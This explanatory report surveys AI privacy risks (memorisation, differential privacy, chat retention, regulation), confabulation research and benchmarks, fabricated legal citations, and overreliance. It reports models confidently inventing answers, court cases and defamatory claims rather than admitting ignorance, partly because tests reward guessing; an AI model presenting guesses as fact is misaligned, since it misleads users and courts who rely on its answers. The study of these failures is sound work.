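*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. Researchers take 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of known training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. If the text came from a web page listing someone's address, a successful continuation could reveal the address.

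A model's output can match a training passage even if the model has not memorised it. A capable model can repeat a passage that is already in the prompt, whether or not it saw that passage in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing training passages with similar ones the model has never seen. If the model reproduces 40 out of 1,000 training passages and 39 out of 1,000 new ones, the test provides almost no evidence of memorisation.

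Some earlier estimates suggest that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training passages, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The range is wide partly because each estimate depends on the models tested and the method used. Memorisation increases with the size of the model and the number of times a passage appears in the data, according to the review of earlier work in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A phone number copied across many websites is therefore at greater risk than one posted once, though researchers have also extracted rare and sensitive text.

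Researchers have also recovered training text from deployed commercial models, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. Much of this recent work concerns copyrighted books, where output is easier to check because researchers have the original text. A model can memorise a medical history in the same way. These experiments show that safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how often ordinary users come across someone else's personal details.

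### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. A training process has this property if, for every possible set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

D is the training data, and D′ is the same data with one piece blanked out. M is the training process, which includes some randomness, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how strong the protection is, and delta (δ) is a very small allowance for cases where it fails. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

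Including your data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance δ. Suppose that, without your data, the company has a one-in-a-million chance of training a model that reveals your illness. The table shows how high that chance could go if the company includes your data, ignoring δ.

| Epsilon | Largest possible multiplier | Highest chance of revealing the illness |
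|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |

An epsilon of zero would give perfect privacy, but the model could learn nothing. An epsilon of 2 allows someone who starts out 50% sure that your data was in the training set to become up to 88% sure by studying the model.

Google used an epsilon of at most 2 for VaultGemma, a small model with one billion weights released in 2025. At each training step, the software limited how far any one passage could change the weights, then added random noise to the combined change. Noise can obscure what the model should learn, so Google averaged each step over about 518,000 passages. It then ran the standard extraction test on roughly a million samples of training text. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation, even counting near matches. Every earlier Gemma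 model had memorised some text, though the newer of those models had memorised less.

The protection made the model much less capable, as a comparison with two models of similar size shows:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2, an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
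| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Private training may not be the only cause of the gap, because VaultGemma also used an older design and training method than Gemma 3.

Differential privacy can also make confabulation worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how many of the factual claims in a model's answers were correct. On science topics, an average of 50.4% were correct for Gemma 3 1B and 39.5% for VaultGemma. One likely reason is that the noise makes obscure facts hard to learn, whether or not they are private. If only one web page gives a person's diagnosis and only one gives the width of a crater on the Moon, the model will struggle to learn either.

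The guarantee also applies to each 1,024-token passage separately, but a person's details may appear in many passages. Google sometimes used the same document up to seven times and treated the copies as separate passages. In the worst case, seven copies would raise the multiplier from 7.4 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, and the guarantee would then put no limit on the one-in-a-million risk in the example. VaultGemma's test results suggest that such leaks are rare in practice, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

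### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model can infer and reveal private facts that it never memorised. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep insulin cool on the number 14 bus, and later mentions a child's exams at a particular school. The model could infer that the person probably has diabetes and that they are a parent, as well as roughly where they live.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the clues are in the conversation and the model only needs general knowledge to connect them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing names doesn't prevent it either. The Stanford study also explains why chats can reveal more than forms or web searches. A form might record that someone has HIV, while a conversation might also reveal how they caught it.

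Developers can train a model to refuse requests to profile a stranger, but they can't remove its ability to draw inferences from scattered details without making it less useful. A doctor might want it to use the same ability to work out a patient's illness.

### Exposed chats and agents with access to files

Sometimes the company that runs a model exposes users' data. On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later let search engines index chats that users had shared with others, and removed the feature after a public backlash. Employees and contractors may also read conversations to improve a model. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

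AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, add another risk because they can reach data the user never typed into a chat, such as old emails. Developers can test agents for leaks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and can also limit which files an agent can open. Limiting access would reduce the damage from a leak however the model behaves.

### What companies do with chats

King and colleagues compared 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers. Most dated from May 2025, but they also included a change Anthropic announced that August. Anthropic had previously trained on users' chats only if they agreed, and it now does so unless they opt out.

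| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Offers a way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, though the route is unclear | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

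Amazon's policies do not mention AI training, but a notice in its chatbot warns that the company may use conversations to improve its models. King and colleagues therefore concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. All six also seem to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

Opting out can greatly shorten the time a company keeps a chat. Anthropic's limit was 30 days for users who had opted out and five years for everyone else. Google normally deleted Gemini chats after 18 months, but it kept them for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Business customers usually get stronger protection because developers exclude their data from training by default.

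The defaults had not changed much by September 2026. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok all collected conversations to improve their models. ChatGPT users can opt out through a setting in the app or a request on OpenAI's privacy website. Neither affects data that OpenAI has already used, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from the blog The AI Downside. The blog also collected complaints from users who said the setting had switched itself back on. Nobody appears to have confirmed these reports, and OpenAI says it respects users' choices.

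The Canadian regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to train on users' conversations, and that the benefits were in proportion to the remaining risk. But three of them said it should have asked for express consent, because many users didn't realise that a chat could become training data or that a stranger might read it. Quebec's regulator said the law there required the training setting to be off by default. OpenAI promised to warn ChatGPT users without an account, before their first message, that it may review and train on their chats.

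### Why deletion and correction are difficult

European and Canadian privacy laws let people ask a company to correct or delete their personal data. This is fairly simple for a customer database, where each person has their own record. A language model has no such record. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and the model uses the same weights to produce text about many different people.

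OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. If someone asks OpenAI to delete their information, it puts the verified details on a blocklist, which stops them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training. But the person has to prove that the information refers only to them, which may be impossible for someone with a common name. A blocklist also does not protect against copies of a model that other people run themselves.

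Replacing the model is a more complete solution, but it is slow. OpenAI retired GPT-4 in April 2025, about two years after releasing it. Someone who asked OpenAI to delete their data soon after the release would have had to rely on the blocklist for most of those two years.

Correcting personal data is similarly difficult. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave someone's date of birth incorrectly. OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. OpenAI can now prompt the model to search the web before answering questions about a person who has asked for a correction. This helps if the correct information is online, but the old association remains in the model's weights.

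Whether the law requires a company to change the model itself depends partly on whether the model contains personal data. OpenAI says its models do not store copies of the text they learned from. Google similarly says in *VaultGemma* that a model can sometimes generate training text without containing a copy of it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that personal information can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the weights look nothing like the original text. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, or getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must decide this case by case, considering all the methods someone would be reasonably likely to use.

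If a model still contains personal data, other companies that use it should check whether its developer collected that data lawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, EU privacy law doesn't apply to the model's operation unless it processes new personal data, even if the developer collected the original data unlawfully. Differential privacy could help a developer prove that a model is anonymous, which gives companies a legal reason to accept some of its drawbacks.

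A regulator could also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete algorithms trained on personal information, but as of 2025 it had taken no privacy action against a developer of large language models. Destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use, to protect a few people's data, would be hard to justify if a blocklist could prevent most of the harm.

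### What regulators and courts have done

Italy's privacy regulator was the first to act. On March 30, 2023, ten days after the fault that exposed chat titles, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data. It lifted the ban in April in return for changes to the service. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the breach and for training on personal data without a proper legal basis.

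A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary, and in February 2024 Ireland's regulator became responsible for supervising the company across Europe. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court therefore ruled that Italy no longer had the authority to finish the case. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), enforcement had produced one fine, which did not survive.

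Ireland's regulator also has the best-known complaint about a false statement. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's regulator, arguing that the answer violated the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months later.

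The evidence in that case is incomplete. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and that noyb released a screenshot instead of the whole conversation. Earlier messages may have influenced the reply. But even an answer that appears only once can do harm if a neighbour or employer sees it.

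Canada's investigation led to more specific changes, though the regulators disagreed about whether they were enough. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI had retired the older models and promised further improvements. Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI's models still broke their laws, because the company had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the data it had taken from websites. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* says that OpenAI will send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

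A US copyright case showed that a company may keep chats after users delete them. In May 2025, at the request of the New York Times and other news organisations, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's logs. The order covered deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI objected that this would force it to abandon privacy protections its users expected. Another judge, Sidney Stein, replied that the company's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

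In January 2026, Stein also upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: the sample was much smaller than the tens of billions of logs available, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the other side could use the material. Two months later, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Even with names removed, the rest of a conversation may still identify the user.

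OpenAI presented itself in this dispute as defending its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. The objection has some force, because a court can't order a company to hand over chats it has erased. But users want to return to old conversations, and the company may need some records to investigate abuse.

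### Whether anyone can undo a leak

Many privacy harms are easier to prevent than to repair. A developer can block a memorised phone number before anyone finds it, or delete a chat before training on it, but after a serious leak it is too late for either. Such a leak can therefore meet OpenAI's criterion that a harm be irremediable, though it will usually not meet its severity criterion.

The likeliest exception would be a breach that exposed every user's conversations. At a service with 1.2 billion users, the damage would reach $200 billion if the average loss were about $167:

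$200 billion ÷ 1.2 billion users ≈ $167 per user

Most people might lose nothing, but others could lose far more to fraud or blackmail. A breach on that scale would probably still fail the criterion that a harm be net new, because thieves could do similar damage by breaking into a large email service. Weak security on the company's servers could also cause such a breach regardless of the model's capabilities, so holding back the next model would not protect the chats already stored there.

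## Confabulation

Language models state falsehoods with confidence for two main reasons. They learn to produce likely text, which leaves them guessing about rare facts, and most of the tests developers compete on score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know". The best models are now much more reliable on rare facts than they were in 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not said what rate of false answers would stop a release. Courts have mostly held the people and businesses that use false output responsible for it.

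### Why models guess at rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

The researchers, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, trace this kind of error to the first stage of training, in which a model learns what text is likely. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in the training data many times, so models rarely get it wrong. A less famous person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays. The model therefore learns to give a date, but not the correct one.

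Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose that half the birthdays on a list are correct and half are random wrong dates. A model can sort the list by accepting every statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The researchers proved that its mistakes in sorting set a minimum for its mistakes in writing:

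Rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (acceptable answers ÷ possible wrong answers) − δ

A question about someone's birthday has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of acceptable to wrong answers is about 0.5%. Delta (δ) measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training data, and is usually small after the first stage of training. If δ is negligible and the model sorts 10% of the list wrongly, at least about 19.5% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

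The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

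Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an earlier version of this rule in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that their original framework has no notion of truth, because it counts anything in the training text as a "fact". A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version assumes that all the training text is true. Real training data contains many errors, which a model may repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher.

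A finished product can still avoid confabulation. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never confabulate. Some errors also have causes other than rare facts. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. This is probably in part because models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right.

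### Why tests reward guessing

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further to make it more useful, and they could use this stage to teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests reward guessing instead. Of the ten tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it, just as a student does better by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam.

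Their solution is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the tester wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose the tester sets t at 0.75. The penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident should then keep quiet, because guessing would lose it points on average:

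0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The table shows how the value of a guess changes with the penalty.

| Model's confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want such penalties added to the main tests of coding, science and mathematics. They doubt that a separate hallucination test would change much while all the others still reward guessing.

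The proposal depends on models' confidence roughly matching their accuracy, so that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after its first stage of training, but less well after reinforcement learning. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use, because a bad gift suggestion does little harm but a wrong answer to a nurse checking a dose could kill a patient.

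The argument slightly understates developers' responsibility, because confabulation is partly a commercial choice. OpenAI can't rewrite every public test, but it decides what to reward in its own training and could penalise wrong answers there if it accepted lower scores on some rankings.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that does penalise guessing. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. Models being tested can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident.

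Another AI model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, which is 24.8 in the units given. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

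The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but kept the same formula in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The OpenAI figure below comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

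| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

Models from different companies differ widely in how often they make up answers, and knowledge doesn't explain the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't know an answer, it usually made one up, while Argon almost always declined to answer.

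A model can even know more, give fewer false answers and still have a worse rate. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions and no partially correct answers:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 700 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 90 |
| "I don't know" | 480 | 210 |
| Hallucination rate | 120 ÷ 600 = 20% | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |

Most people would prefer the new model because it gives 30 fewer false answers. Its rate is still higher, because there are far fewer questions left where it could admit ignorance.

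Google's two models are a less clear-cut case. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11% instead of 4%. As a share of all the questions, false answers rose from about 2% (4% of the 52% that Argon didn't get right) to about 4.6% (11% of Carbon's 42%). The benchmark's main score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which puts Carbon ahead by 54 to 46. With a penalty of nine points, the order would reverse:

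Carbon: 58 − 9 × 4.6 ≈ 17

Argon: 48 − 9 × 2.1 ≈ 29

This comparison is rough, because the models might have answered more cautiously if they had been told about the larger penalty. It suggests that Carbon is the better choice where a wrong answer does little harm, as in a pub quiz, and Argon where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as in a pharmacy.

Models have improved a great deal on this benchmark. When it launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best score was 4.8. Less than a year later, Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. But progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate at maximum effort from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

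The incentives also seem to be changing. AA-Omniscience is now one of the nine tests behind Artificial Analysis' overall model ranking, and in September a lower hallucination rate helped Argon match GPT-6 Astra there, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The company also runs a test of legal work in which an otherwise perfect document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had called for such changes. But GPT-6.2 Astra still came second overall with a hallucination rate of 59%, so a model that often guesses can still rank highly.

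### False citations in court

Court filings are the best public record of confabulation in real work, because the other side and the judge can look up every case a lawyer cites. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in a suit against an airline cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A New York judge fined them $5,000 in June 2023.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, keeps a database of court decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had made up, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It has grown quickly:

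| Date | Decisions worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | More than 1,300 | heise online |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* takes the April figure from the US broadcaster NPR. The newest count comes from a blog post by the legal software company Vaquill, which found that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States.

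The total tripled in under ten months. More lawyers and members of the public were using AI, and judges had learned to look for fake citations, so the increase doesn't mean that models had become more likely to invent cases. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so the database can't show what share of them contain fake citations. It also leaves out errors that no one noticed.

The damage varies from case to case. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin said that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned that such errors waste the court's time and the other side's money, and could harm the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

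### False answers about news and in medical notes

News is harder to check than court citations, and most readers won't try. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a BBC-led study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current events and assessed the answers.

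The EBU-BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, but that figure covers more than confabulation. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included cases where an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The 20% figure is the better guide to how often the assistants misinformed people.

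Gemini also pulled the average up, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%:

(4 × 45% − 76%) ÷ 3 ≈ 35%

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025, and the EBU and BBC noted some progress between the two. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Developers have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, so the figures describe only the 2025 versions.

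Writing medical notes is a different test, because the model is given the facts in a transcript. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a study in which a language model wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of the notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of those to be major errors, which could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

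Even an error rate of 1.47% adds up across the many notes a clinic writes. A hundred notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 44 false sentences, about 19 of them serious. But doctors who write their own notes make mistakes too, and by improving the instructions and the process, the researchers brought major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for people. A hospital that rejected the tool because it sometimes confabulates might end up with worse records.

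### What developers do about it

Developers treat confabulation as a product quality issue. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "Factuality" as a selling point alongside professional work and coding. OpenAI also reports tests for false answers in its system cards, but its Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for them.

The advantage of this approach is that customers want accurate answers and can switch to a competitor if they don't get them. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to reduce confabulation than, say, a bias that only rejected job applicants experience. This incentive is weakest for errors that customers never discover.

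Developers address confabulation mainly with factuality tests, warnings and search tools. Tests can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but a company's own figures can be hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The stated rate for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the reported improvement grew from roughly threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the available model's performance.

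A reader could easily have seen both that 2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% for the same model within a week. The two can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis chooses very hard questions, turns off search and counts only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. But without a common test, each developer can advertise the number that makes its model look best.

Warnings are easy to add and accurate, but they don't help users work out which answer to doubt. A notice under every chat that the model can make mistakes applies equally to an answer about the capital of France and one about an obscure court case. Users would learn much more if the model's answer marked a particular date as uncertain. People also stop checking a tool that is usually right, which is a form of overreliance.

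Search helps more, since a model that can find someone's birthday doesn't have to guess it. Several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that search reduces hallucinations. It doesn't eliminate them, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialist legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Search can also create a new kind of error, where the model links to a real page that doesn't support its claim.

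None of these measures includes a public limit on false answers, and Cohere's rule against regressions sets no maximum either. A developer could publish separate limits for medical, legal and general questions. A single limit for every use would make little sense, for the same reasons that a single penalty is hard to choose.

### Who is responsible for false output

Courts have been strictest with lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file. In one case that AFP describes, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". One US state has changed its rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are accurate. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the errors have persisted despite court orders, formal ethics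 opinions and training courses.

A business can also be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

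Developers have been harder to hold responsible. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the American radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT's answer to a journalist included a false claim that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had quickly discovered the error and never published the claim, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent or that the claim had harmed him. The judge also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could produce false information.

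The result might have been different if the journalist had believed the claim and printed it. But under this reasoning, warnings help developers legally even though they may do little to stop people from believing what they read. Air Canada couldn't expect its customer to double-check the chatbot, while OpenAI could point to notices telling its users to check. A patient who follows false advice from a general chatbot has no professional duty to verify it, as a lawyer would, but also has no airline or similar business to sue, and would probably have to show that the developer had been careless. Carelessness would be easier to show if developers had published an accuracy standard that a court could hold them to.

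## Overreliance and emotional dependence

People can rely on AI too much in three ways. They may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it (automation bias). They may lose a skill, or never learn it, because the AI does the work. Or they may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Experiments show that even trained professionals accept wrong answers, while most studies of skill loss cover small groups or short periods. Emotional dependence seems to affect a very small share of users, but on a service as large as ChatGPT that can mean more than a million people. OpenAI now tests for it before releasing a model, but started only after families had sued over suicides.

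### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice and seeing how much worse they do. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this with doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and each worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

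The errors affected three of the six cases. Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine, reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. That is a gap of 11.6 points, though Patel gives it as 14, perhaps after a statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would average about 23 points:

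11.6 × 2 ≈ 23

The course on using AI clearly didn't protect these doctors. But every doctor in the trial had ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have done better without it. That depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose error-free advice raises a doctor's score by 5 points compared with working alone. Faulty advice then leaves the doctor 18 points worse off than working alone, and the tool helps on average as long as less than about 22% of its advice is faulty:

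5 ÷ 23 ≈ 22%

The tool in this trial was wrong in half of all cases. A good medical tool should be wrong far less often, but its rare errors could be harder to catch. Frequent errors give doctors a reason to stay alert, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row may stop checking. The trial was too short to show how doctors behave after such a long run of good suggestions.

### Losing a skill, or never gaining it

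The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centers in Poland that introduced an AI tool for spotting them at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. After the tool arrived, they did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared the examinations without AI before and after that date, as The ASCO Post reports:

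| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenomas found in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centers introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop of 6 points means the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than 6 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and suspected that overreliance was part of the cause.

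This was a before-and-after comparison with no similar group of centers that never adopted AI. Something else may have changed that winter, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study covers only about three months before and three months after, so it can't show whether the decline would have continued or whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. It also can't distinguish a loss of skill from a drop in attention. A doctor who expects a screen to highlight growths may search less carefully when the screen is off, while still knowing what to look for.

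Beginners may never build the skill at all. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 software developers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure what the developers would know a year later.

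*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When the researchers made help easier to get, people asked for it more. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Because people chose whether to ask, some of that gap may come from existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't. The researchers link the weaker results to help that replaces a person's own reasoning, so how people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it.

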